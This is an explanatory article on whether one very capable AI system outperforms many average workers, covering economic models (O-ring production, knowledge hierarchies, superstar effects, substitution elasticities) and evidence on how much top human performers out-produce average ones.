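# Whether one very capable AI system outperforms many average workers

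## What is being compared

Economists, AI developers and AI safety researchers disagree about how much one very capable AI system could do compared with many average workers. In this debate, a very capable system is one that does a given kind of mental work better than the best people do. Part of the disagreement is economic, about whether such a system would get more done than the workers. The other part is about whether the system, or whoever controls it, would have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals combined, even when they resist. Greater output does not guarantee that advantage, since a firm can outproduce each of its competitors for decades without ever being able to overrule them all. Most of the evidence comes from people, because economists and psychologists have studied star performers and teams for far longer than capable AI has existed.

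### A country of geniuses

The best-known recent form of the question comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The essay describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could work alone on a task for days or weeks and use a computer to do anything a person working remotely can do. The resources used to train it could then run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. Amodei summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Fortune (2026) reported that he used the phrase again in January 2026, warning that such a country might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

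Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines two claims, that the geniuses are better than anyone alive and that there are millions of them. He doesn't always separate the two. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster if there were many more talented researchers, and he offers this as another way of saying that the returns to intelligence are high. But having more researchers is different from having smarter ones, and much of the argument about very capable AI depends on which one produces the gains.

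### Four questions that run together

Suppose a company can spend the same budget on either one very capable system or as many average workers as the money would hire, and wants to know which gets more done. The answer depends on the price of the AI system, which keeps changing. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that a debugging job that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 in pay would cost $1 to $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5. At those prices, one engineer's hourly pay covers 5 to 100 such jobs by the model, so the AI side has the advantage in quantity when budgets are equal.

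The price of a given level of performance also falls fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the decline at about 13-fold a year since 2023, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* also reports that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A top system may therefore be expensive at first and cheap within a year or two, so an equal-cost comparison means little without a date. It also requires a job that both the system and the workers can do.

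When one system is compared with a whole profession, such as all the world's programmers, the comparison depends on capacity rather than cost. Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI had the hardware to run in 2025. It divided an estimated 19 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or a fragment of one, by the number of tokens equivalent to a person's working day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, the result is about 80 million workers. If the conversion is instead based on how many tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known amount of time, the result is 2.4 to 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that AI could already do. That interval is too wide to settle whether one company's models could match a single mid-sized profession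 or several large ones. The supply is growing, and Epoch AI later estimated that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models at once.

A profession has more than its number of workers, though. Much of what its members know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot easily explain it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, point out that such knowledge is hard to pass on to other people or to machines, so it stays dispersed among the people who have it. An AI system with the capacity of a million accountants would not necessarily know what a million accountants know about their clients.

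The comparison also depends on whether the AI system is isolated or embedded. An isolated system must act with few outside resources and without willing human partners. An embedded system works through existing firms, equipment, markets and laws. Amodei's genius is embedded because it orders materials, directs experiments and gives instructions to people. Without suppliers and laboratory staff, it could write excellent plans but not carry them out. The distinction matters for decisive advantage because many of the ways rivals can resist a system involve cutting it off. For example, suppliers can stop selling to it and banks can freeze its accounts. The same system could be embedded while it writes software for paying customers and close to isolated once those customers regard it as a threat.

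The remaining comparison is between a single agent and thousands of copies of a single model, where each copy is a running instance of that model. A single agent, however capable, works on one task at a time, while the copies can work on thousands at once. People describe both as "one AI", and they may be right.

### What counts as one system

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. Some copies test the network, and others consult models from different companies. The original and its copies could be counted as one agent or as eighteen.

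Hardware does not determine what counts as one AI system because, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, one conversation can be processed across several machines, and a single chip can handle many conversations in parallel. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers instead ties the individual to a conversation's memory thread. By that count, a popular model amounts to millions of individuals, and an individual can survive a change of model mid-conversation as long as the new model takes over the conversation so far.

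Arbel and colleagues, who are interested in legal liability, count agents by their goals. They compare two pairs of twins. In one pair, each sister cares only about herself, so the law has to treat them as two agents and punish the one who did wrong. In the other, both sisters are content whenever either gets what she wants. Punishing one of them deters neither, so for legal purposes the pair is a single agent. This test is hard to apply to AI because nobody can read a model's goals directly, and whether two copies behave alike doesn't reliably show whether they share a goal.

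The right count depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to measure how much work gets done, it matters what the copies share. They share knowledge, because a model's know-how sits in its weights, the numbers that training sets. Chatterji and colleagues observe that this know-how passes from machine to machine when the weights are copied. No human profession can train a new member that way. The copies also share errors. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that even if every instance of a current model were Einstein's equal, their biases would be strongly correlated. A hundred copies of Einstein, he suggests, might have been slower to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein with one Bohr to disagree with. Trammell thinks this weakness is temporary because developers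 can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter brains, and he expects teams of AI systems to become more varied in their thinking than human teams.

Counting AI systems by their goals matters more for decisive advantage. A model that serves a million customers works toward all of their goals, and some of these conflict. For example, copies of the model may be drafting briefs for both sides of the same lawsuit. The copies count as one contender only if they pursue a common goal, however capable they are.

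### Best attempt, total and weakest part

Whether one outstanding worker beats many ordinary ones also depends on how the separate contributions combine, and everyday work offers very different cases.

Only the best attempt at a mathematical proof counts, because one correct proof settles the theorem however many other attempts fail. If none of a thousand mathematicians could find the proof alone, their thousand separate attempts leave the problem open. Adding mathematicians helps to the extent that they bring different ideas, which gives someone a chance of finding the right one.

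In parcel delivery, by contrast, the total number of parcels delivered matters, so a courier who is twice as fast is worth only two ordinary couriers. Traffic limits how fast even the best driver can be. Many ordinary couriers will easily deliver more than one excellent courier unless the gap in ability is enormous.

A single failed part, such as a seal, can destroy a rocket however good its engine is, so a genius who designs only the engine does not make the launch much safer. An AI system good enough to do or check every part would make it much safer, as would a large staff of people who are careful but not brilliant.

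In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner gave these types their usual names, calling best-attempt tasks disjunctive, totals additive and weakest-part tasks conjunctive. *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon teaching notes on group work, adds that in a disjunctive task the group has to recognise its best member. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so a group tends to recognise a good one. But a good business strategy can look just like a bad one until years later, so a group may well pass over the person who thought of it. The notes also list a compensatory type, in which members' errors cancel when the group averages their judgments, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an animal.

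Extra copies of one model help more with some of these types of task than with others. When the work consists of many separate pieces, as with parcels, each extra copy adds its full output. On a proof, a thousand copies that all try the same approach achieve little more than one. Averaging the copies' answers does not remove an error that they all make. On a rocket, a shared blind spot could leave the same flaw in every part the copies designed, and the copies assigned to inspect the parts might miss it too.

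Whether a group outperforms the best individual can depend on the task. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people worked on 20 tasks, at three levels of complexity, either alone or in groups of three or six. Across tasks, groups did anything from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone. These groups were far smaller than an industry, and the figures do not transfer to AI. But if the better performer changes from task to task even among a few people, the comparison between one AI system and many workers is also unlikely to have a single answer for all kinds of work.

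Real jobs combine these types of task. A hospital needs one doctor who recognises the rare disease, enough nurses to vaccinate everyone who comes, and an operating theatre where nobody forgets to sterilise the instruments. A very capable system could greatly improve diagnosis without shortening the queue for vaccinations.

### Bottlenecks and the returns to intelligence

Economists call two inputs substitutes if one can replace the other, as one courier can replace another. They call them complements if each is worth more when there is more of the other, as with a courier and a van. When inputs are complements, the scarce one becomes a bottleneck that limits total output however much the others improve. Amodei's example is an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

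Amodei proposes to think about intelligence in terms of its marginal returns, meaning what a little more of it adds, given everything else already in place. He asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. This is different from the total value of intelligence. An air force needs pilots, but a tenth pilot adds almost nothing when there are only nine planes. Chatterji and colleagues restate the idea by treating intelligence as an input to production, alongside labour and capital. They consider the extreme case in which intelligence becomes so abundant that another unit is worth almost nothing. Profits might then go to whoever owns the inputs that are still scarce.

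Amodei lists five things that could become scarce in this way: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability of complex systems, what laws and people allow, and the laws of physics. Cells, for example, grow at their own pace. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Trammell's example is a robot factory. Its productivity will not double in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers join the team, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, usually over several rounds.

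In other cases, intelligence itself seems to have been the limiting factor. Biologists had known since the 1980s of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but by Amodei's account it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. He also expects bottlenecks to loosen with time, since a clever enough system may find an experiment that avoids the slow step. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Most of the disagreement lies between those two positions.

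### Three views

One view is that a system that thinks better than any person will outperform any number of less intelligent minds, because it will find plans and inventions that they would not and use them to get whatever it lacks at the start. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar position against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008.

Others expect a large economy of specialists to prevail because useful knowledge and equipment are spread across millions of people and firms. Even the most capable newcomer has to trade with them, and their combined abilities grow as they adopt the same technology.

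A third group holds that physical and social bottlenecks limit both one very capable system and many average workers, because experiments, construction and public consent take time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses one formula under which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up progress in AI software only about thirtyfold.

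## Economic models of skill and numbers

### One formula for the best, the average and the weakest

Best-attempt, total and weakest-part tasks look like separate problems, but economists can describe all of them with one formula, the generalised mean. If n workers have abilities a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, their joint result is

y = [(1/n) Σ aᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The formula raises each ability to the power ρ, averages the results, and takes the 1/ρ power to return to the original scale. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, and multiplying it by n gives the total. A higher ρ gives larger abilities more weight, so y approaches the best member's value as ρ rises toward infinity and the weakest member's value as ρ falls toward minus infinity.

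Suppose nine workers have an ability of 10 and the tenth has an ability of 100. The average is 19, while the result is about 79 at ρ = 10 and about 11 at ρ = −1. If the tenth worker's ability were 1,000 instead, the average would rise to 109 and the maximum to 1,000, but the result at ρ = −1 would rise only from 10.99 to 11.10. Two people who agree exactly on an AI system's ability could therefore disagree almost a hundredfold about what a team would achieve with it.

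A generalised mean, however, does not reflect the size of a group, so ten workers of equal ability have the same mean as ten thousand of them. To compare a genius with a crowd, we can drop the 1/n and use the sum. For positive ρ, a thousand workers of ability 1 then produce 1,000^(1/ρ) together. One person needs an ability of 1,000 to match them if ρ = 1, but only about 32 if ρ = 2, and about 4 if ρ = 5. How much skill can make up for numbers therefore depends on ρ, and the formula does not determine its value. Researchers have estimated it for scientific teams, but one job can contain tasks with very different values of ρ.

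### When every task has to go well

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because cold weather at launch made one kind, seals called O-rings, malfunction. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) built a model of production around such failures. A product needs n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker does a task. For example, a worker with a q of 0.9 might do the task perfectly nine times out of ten and ruin the product the tenth time. Expected output is proportional to all the q values multiplied together.

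If a product requires twenty tasks, each done by a different worker at a quality of 0.9, it keeps 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, of its potential value. Replacing one worker with a genius who performs the task perfectly raises that to only 0.135, an 11% increase. Improving all twenty workers to 0.99 raises it to 0.82, an almost sevenfold increase.

In Kremer's model, a 1% improvement in any task raises output by 1%, however good or bad the other workers are, whereas in a weakest-part task only improving the weakest part helps. Small shortfalls in skill across many tasks greatly reduce output in Kremer's model because their effects multiply.

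Kremer assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain of tasks, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. But he lets firms run as many separate chains as they like, so more workers can still make up for lower skill. If each chain has twenty tasks, seven chains of workers with a skill level of 0.9 produce slightly more on average than one chain at 0.99. The seven chains need 140 people, while the single chain needs 20, or one AI system that does all twenty tasks at 0.99.

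If the goal is a single working product, the crowd needs more chains. If mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the product, fourteen chains at 0.9 have a better than 82% chance of producing at least one success, which is higher than the chance for a single chain at 0.99. That requires 280 people, enough materials for fourteen attempts, and someone who can tell which attempt worked.

Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, but copies of one AI model would share errors, which could help or hurt. Suppose copies do all twenty tasks, each with a q of 0.9, and all of them fail on the same occasions. The failures would then occur in the same products, so 90% of products would be sound instead of 12%. But running fourteen chains with those copies would be no safer than running one, because all fourteen would fail together.

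In the model, a skilled worker is also worth more beside other skilled workers, who are less likely to ruin the product, so the firms with the best staff bid the most for more good staff. Kremer points out that secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, which fits this kind of matching. By the same logic, a firm of average workers would waste part of what a very capable AI system can do, and its owner would do better to pair it with excellent people or more copies of itself.

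If the tasks come in sequence and workers can discard faulty items along the way, the best workers belong at the end, where a mistake ruins the most completed work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he painted the face and hands. One very capable system among many average workers would then be most useful on the final task.

Kremer cites several facts about wages and firms that fit his model, but he accepts that each could have other causes. He does not test whether real tasks multiply in this way, and many probably don't. For example, a memo with a typing error is still mostly usable.

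### Automating part of a job

The same multiplication can apply to the tasks within one person's job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use it to study what happens when machines take over some of a worker's tasks. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay from the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, describes a worker who splits a fixed number of hours evenly among n tasks, with the quality of each task proportional to the hours spent on it. When machines take k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining n − k and does each of them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

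If machines take over five of a worker's ten tasks and do them exactly as well as the worker did, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, and the quality of each doubles. Because the qualities multiply, output rises 32-fold (2⁵). If the machines were only half as good as the worker, output would be the same as before they took over the tasks.

A 32-fold gain from automating half a job is hard to believe, and it depends on the assumption that doubling the time spent on a task always doubles its quality. In Kremer's model, quality (q) cannot exceed 1, so a worker who already performs at 0.9 on the five remaining tasks could raise output by at most 69% by perfecting them all. Workers surely do better when they can focus on fewer tasks, but the size of the gain depends on how much the extra time improves their work.

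Other results from Gans and Goldfarb depend less on that assumption. Automating one task changes what a firm gains from automating the next, so firms may automate tasks in bundles and in sudden steps, even while the machines improve smoothly. Partial automation can also raise a worker's income, because the tasks that people still do limit the value of everything the machines do. If a system does nineteen of twenty tasks very well, the person who does the twentieth becomes more valuable until the system can do that task too. According to the essay, long-haul truck drivers have less of this protection than management consultants because driving makes up most of a truck driver's job.

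Firms may also give AI a task that an average worker still does better. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step alone or with AI, or AI can do it as part of an unbroken run of automated steps, which they call a chain. Keeping a chain intact can be worth more than having a person do one step in the middle slightly better. A small improvement in AI can then produce a large gain in productivity, for instance if one newly reliable step joins two chains.

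### Intelligence and physical inputs

Economists apply the generalised mean to inputs as well as to people. They usually describe ρ through the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. Inputs are complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers whatever people could do virtually, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take, because someone has to be in the room. Total output is a weighted version of the same formula:

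Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight on the physical side. With equal weights and both inputs at 1, output is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, raising intelligence to 100 while physical input stays at 1 increases output only to 1.98, and output can never exceed 2. If the elasticity is 2, the same change increases output to about 30, and output has no upper limit.

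| Elasticity of substitution | Output with intelligence at 10 | Output with intelligence at 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

Kording and Marinescu call this levelling off intelligence saturation. Once every excavator digs in the best place at the best speed, better planning doesn't increase the amount of earth moved. The height of the ceiling depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.9, they are still complements, but the ceiling is so high that it would hardly constrain anyone.

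Much depends on the elasticity, but Kording and Marinescu write that "there is no direct measurement of ρ" between the two sectors. They take a figure of 0.6 from studies of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing, reasoning that machines resemble physical input and workers resemble intelligence. They also try values from 0.5 to 0.9, and 1.33 in one simulation. The ceiling also depends on the weight τ. They set τ at 0.2 to illustrate a particular path of wages, which raises the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.6 from 2.83 to about 11.

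The manufacturing figure may not apply to AI. Factory workers supply physical labor as well as thought, so how easily machines replace them doesn't measure how easily intelligence can replace physical inputs. Historical data also don't include a hundredfold increase in intelligence. And intelligence can change what a task requires, as when a video call replaces a business trip. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity.

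Physical input, P, also grows. The ceiling in the formula is proportional to P, so an AI system that helped people build machines faster would raise its own ceiling. Kording and Marinescu cite figures showing that capital input in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, and that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. These changes are slower than the progress of AI, but capital growing at 3.4% a year nearly doubles in two decades.

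Jones and Tonetti (2026) study the same process in the history of American economic growth. They find, in preliminary estimates, that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation has mattered mainly because it moved more and more tasks from workers to these faster-improving machines. If AI speeds up that movement, calculations that hold the physical sector fixed will understate AI's effect.

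There is also evidence for saturation. The price of computing power has halved roughly every two years for decades, yet Kording and Marinescu report that information technology added no more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. That is much less than expected if cheap information processing could easily replace everything else. This evidence applies less well to systems that can also decide what to do with the information.

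The formula puts one genius and many ordinary minds into the same quantity, I, so it cannot be used to determine which is better. Kording and Marinescu measure AI as effective computing power, meaning hardware adjusted for how fully and efficiently it runs, so a thousand mediocre systems could count for as much as one brilliant one. If saturation is real, it limits both equally. Forethought's thirtyfold limit on progress in AI software comes from a similar formula, with computing power as the fixed input.

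### How far one expert can reach

The models described so far give each worker a fixed place in production. But an outstanding person can sometimes serve many more people than an ordinary one, and this wider reach can matter more than the difference in skill. A singer, for example, can record a song once and sell it to millions, while a surgeon treats one patient at a time.

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how small differences in talent become large differences in earnings. In a simplified version of the idea, a performer's revenue per customer is proportional to talent, and the cost of serving customers rises faster than their number. If serving twice as many customers costs four times as much, a performer with 10% more talent serves 10% more customers and earns 21% more profit. The same lead in talent is worth more when costs rise more slowly. If serving twice as many customers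 costs only 2.14 times as much, 10% more talent brings nearly three times the profit.

Rosen also argued that lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent, since an evening of mediocre singers does not add up to one great performance. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, argues that the model works without this assumption. Earnings rise disproportionately with talent because more talented people produce more, so the superstar effect can appear even where customers would accept a larger amount of lower quality at the right price.

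An AI system can serve more customers at unusually little extra cost, because anyone who has the weights can copy them almost for free, though every copy needs chips to run on. A model slightly better than its rivals could therefore win most of the customers for some kind of work. But its earnings would be a poor measure of how much better it is. If a singer who is 1% better than the runner-up takes the entire market, the audience gains only 1%, and loses only that much if the singer falls ill. Customers of an AI company that dominated in this way could likewise switch to a rival at little loss, so the company would not have a decisive advantage.

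### Experts who answer only the hard questions

Experts can also extend their reach by leaving the easy work to others. In the model of knowledge hierarchies that Luis Garicano published in 2000, workers attempt problems and pass on only those they cannot solve. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version in which knowledge runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of problems that a person can solve alone. If each request for help takes up a fraction h of the expert's time, an expert can support

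n = 1/[h(1 − z)]

workers of knowledge z. Suppose workers can solve 80% of their problems and each question takes a tenth of the expert's time. One expert can then support 50 workers, who between them send up ten questions. If the expert can solve 95% of all problems, the group solves 47.5 instead of the 40 that the workers would have managed alone. The expert has added 7.5 solutions, compared with 0.95 from working independently.

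A perfect expert would add 10 solutions. More talent could not increase that number, because ten questions fill the expert's time, and in this model an expert's contribution can never exceed 1/h. Improving from 95% to perfection adds 2.5 solutions to the group, whereas halving the time per question instead would add 7.5, provided there were enough workers to ask. A very capable expert at the top of a hierarchy soon runs out of time, but an AI system can answer many questions at once by running more copies.

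*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviews the empirical literature on knowledge hierarchies, which was still young, and concludes that it had so far confirmed many of the theory's main implications. That evidence concerns firms made up of people, so it does not show how companies will organise themselves around AI.

Ide and Talamàs add an AI with a fixed level of knowledge to the hierarchy. It can work independently, attempt problems as a worker, or answer questions as an expert. Every copy has the same knowledge, so a firm gains nothing by passing one copy's unsolved problems to another.

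In the model's main case, there is more computing power than people have time to work with, but less than the economy could use. An AI that knows as much as an ordinary worker takes over routine work, and some people move up to handle the exceptions. An AI that knows as much as a human expert instead pushes some people out of expert work and into routine work. It may also create firms in which one human expert supervises many AI workers, and which produce more than any firm did before. If each question takes a tenth of the expert's time, one expert could supervise 100 AI workers that solve 90% of their problems, or 1,000 that solve 99%. The most knowledgeable people gain from AI in every version of this case.

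The results change if computing power is so plentiful that AI can take up every opportunity for production. The price of computing power then falls to zero, and everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable people keep their jobs because they can solve problems the AI cannot.

That last result follows from Ide and Talamàs's assumption that human knowledge ranges up to 1 while the AI's stays below 1, so some people always know more than the AI. Their main analysis is therefore not about a very capable system. They treat a perfect AI separately because the results change abruptly when the AI's knowledge reaches 1.

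The model also ranks all knowledge on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve everything that others can, but real experts have gaps. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) gives each problem two dimensions, with the AI stronger than people in one and weaker in the other. Suppose a person has knowledge of 0.9 in one dimension and 0.3 in the other, the AI has the reverse, and the difficulty of each dimension is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Alone, each solves 27% of problems. Together, they solve 45% if they can only exchange complete solutions and 81% if they can combine partial ones.

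Whether people can combine partial solutions with AI also affects pay. When the AI improves where it is already strong, labour income rises in either case. When it improves where it is weak, labour income falls if partial solutions combine, but can rise if only complete ones count. In the 2024 version of *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs assumed that partial solutions always combine and concluded that improvement in a weak dimension always lowers labour income. Changing that assumption reversed the result in some cases. Which assumption describes real work with AI is an empirical question. For instance, an AI that excels at diagnosis may be worth little to a doctor who can't explain its findings, because the patient needs both the right diagnosis and a clear conversation about it.

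### Where a scarce genius adds most

In Garicano's model, workers find out how hard a problem is by trying to solve it. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) instead assumes a manager who already knows how hard each question is and decides who should answer it. Amodei's "country of geniuses" prompted the paper, and its model is the one that most directly compares exceptional minds with ordinary ones.

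Agrawal and colleagues place questions along a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. Nearby questions have similar answers, and uncertainty grows in proportion to the distance d from the known answer. Routine workers, such as a medical resident working through the standard list of diagnoses, can only extrapolate from it. Their answer is worth 1 − d/q, which falls from 1 at the known answer to zero at distance q. Beyond q they do better to say nothing, because a bad guess would do more harm than no answer.

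In the paper's model, geniuses can work out the exact answer to any question, but the effort grows with the square of the question's distance, d, from existing knowledge. Their answer is worth 1 − ηd², where η measures how much effort new knowledge takes. One of the paper's examples is a specialist who diagnoses an unusual case.

The manager should send a scarce genius where the genius adds the most value over a routine worker, rather than simply to the hardest questions. The genius adds d/q − ηd² within distance q, and the full 1 − ηd² beyond it, where routine workers contribute nothing. If q = 0.25 and η = 2, a routine worker's answer at a distance of 0.1 is worth 0.6 and a genius's is worth 0.98, so the genius adds 0.38. At 0.25, the routine worker's answer is worth nothing and the genius adds 0.875. At 0.5, the farthest point, the genius adds 0.5 because the work costs more. The genius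 is therefore most useful at 0.25, the edge of what routine workers can do.

The edge is the best place only if η is at most 1/(2q²). If η is higher, the genius should start inside the routine workers' territory, at distance 1/(2ηq). With q = 0.4 and η = 4, for example, that distance is about 0.31, and the genius adds 0.39 there, compared with 0.36 at the edge. This exception is fairly narrow because Agrawal and colleagues assume that η is at most 4, so that geniuses are useful everywhere, and under that assumption the edge is best whenever q is below about 0.35.

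They then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which are at best as efficient as human ones. At first, routine workers keep the same questions. The AI takes over moderately hard questions and some previously unanswered ones, while human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where any efficiency advantage matters most. Once the manager reassigns everyone, routine workers lose all their questions if the AI's cost parameter is at most 1/q². With q = 0.25 that limit is 16, so an AI eight times as inefficient as the human geniuses in the example would still displace every routine worker.

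This result depends on AI being free to use apart from the effort of creating knowledge. Routine workers are almost as good as geniuses on questions close to the known answer, so even a small charge for AI would matter. Suppose the AI is as efficient as the human geniuses in the example but costs 0.1 more per question than a routine worker. Routine workers would then keep the questions within about 0.025 of the known answer, or 5% of the total. A higher charge would leave them more questions. The model also leaves out the O-ring problem, because a wrong answer to one question does not spoil the others.

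Human geniuses keep their advantage at the far end of the line only because the AI is assumed to be no more efficient than the best people. A very capable system would be more efficient, so that advantage would disappear. With unlimited copies of the AI available, the manager would then have no reason to send people there.

Agrawal and colleagues also treat new knowledge as "ephemeral", so a genius answers one question and leaves nothing for others to build on. This assumption leaves out one of the main ways exceptional people help ordinary ones. With q = 0.25, routine workers cannot answer any question between 0.75 and 1. If a genius answered the question at 0.75 and published the result, routine workers could extrapolate from it across that whole range. A few geniuses and many routine workers would then be complements, and the value of each new discovery would depend on how many people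 could use it.

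## How much more the best people produce

Economic models of skill take differences in ability as given, so they cannot show how large those differences are. In studies that measure people at work, the top performers produce from about one and a half times to more than ten times the average. The figure depends on the job and, even more, on what the researchers count.

### Bell curves and heavy tails

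Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, compared how much workers' output varies in jobs of different complexity. They corrected for measurement error and for samples that covered only part of the full range of workers. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

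If output follows a bell curve, the top 1% of workers would average about 1.5 times normal output in the simplest jobs, 1.9 times in the middle group and 2.3 times in the most complex. Where workers' contributions simply add up, two or three average workers could then replace one of the best. For AI, the trend matters more than the exact figures because it suggests superior ability is worth more in jobs that demand more thought.

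In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged the assumption that individual performance follows a bell curve. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They compared how well each sample fit a bell curve and a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are much more common. The power law fit better in 186 of the 198.

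Their largest study covered 490,185 researchers who had published in the top five journals of 54 fields over nine and a half years. If output in agriculture followed a bell curve, about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have had ten or more papers, but 460 did. Across all fields, the top 1% of researchers produced 10% of the output, so their average output was ten times the average for the whole sample.

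That tenfold gap is hard to interpret. The sample leaves out everyone who published nothing in those journals, and including them would widen the gap. But every co-author gets full credit for a paper, so the head of a busy laboratory can collect dozens of papers that other people mostly wrote. The test also shows only which of two curves fits better, not whether either fits well.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that many of these heavy tails come from the way researchers measure performance. They argued that a suitable measure must reflect behaviour, combine many behaviours, and include the full range of both workers and performance. It must also cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and not be distorted by people's motives. In data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, measures that failed one or more of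 these conditions could produce a heavy tail. Measures that came closer to meeting all seven conditions fitted a bell curve better.

O'Boyle and Aguinis used Grammy nominations as one of their measures. A bell curve predicts that 5 of the 3,313 nominees would have more than ten nominations, but 64 did. However, the sample includes only people with at least one nomination, and it doesn't measure the rest of their work. Nominations also don't distinguish a musician who narrowly misses one every year from a musician who can barely play.

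The two sides partly measure different things. Chambers (2016) found that managers' assessments of performance fitted a bell curve best, whereas objective measures fitted an exponential curve, which has a longer upper tail. O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded samples that relied only on supervisors' ratings, because employers often train supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve. Objective measures are more relevant than ratings to whether one AI system could outproduce many workers, but they also depend more on things other than the worker.

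The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours concludes in *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) that no single type of distribution fits all work. Among the heavy-tailed measures it reviewed, such as income, media sales and citations, the top 10% account for between a third and almost all of the total. At the extreme, about 1% of founders in a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator held 80% of the equity. Performance in many regular jobs is much more even.

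### The ten times programmer

The claim that the best programmers are ten times as productive as others goes back to Sackman, Erikson and Grant's *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), which was designed to test whether people debug programs faster at a terminal connected to the computer or by submitting each run and waiting two hours for the result. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote and debugged two programs, one that solved algebraic equations and one that found the way through a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman and colleagues noted that the long tail consisted of slow performers and recommended finding ways to weed them out.

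Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, points out that the slower of those two programmers wrote in machine language and had to wait for results, while the faster used a high-level language at a terminal. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributes only a 5 to 1 range to the programmers themselves. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, makes fewer adjustments and finds a maximum of 14 to 1 among people working under the same conditions, or 9.5 to 1 after also excluding those who used the low-level language.

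By then, according to Dickey, the original figure had spread from a 1968 NATO conference on software engineering to the trade press and then to textbooks, so many apparently separate sources were repeating one experiment. *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, by the software consultancy Construx, cites the same experiment as the first evidence for tenfold differences.

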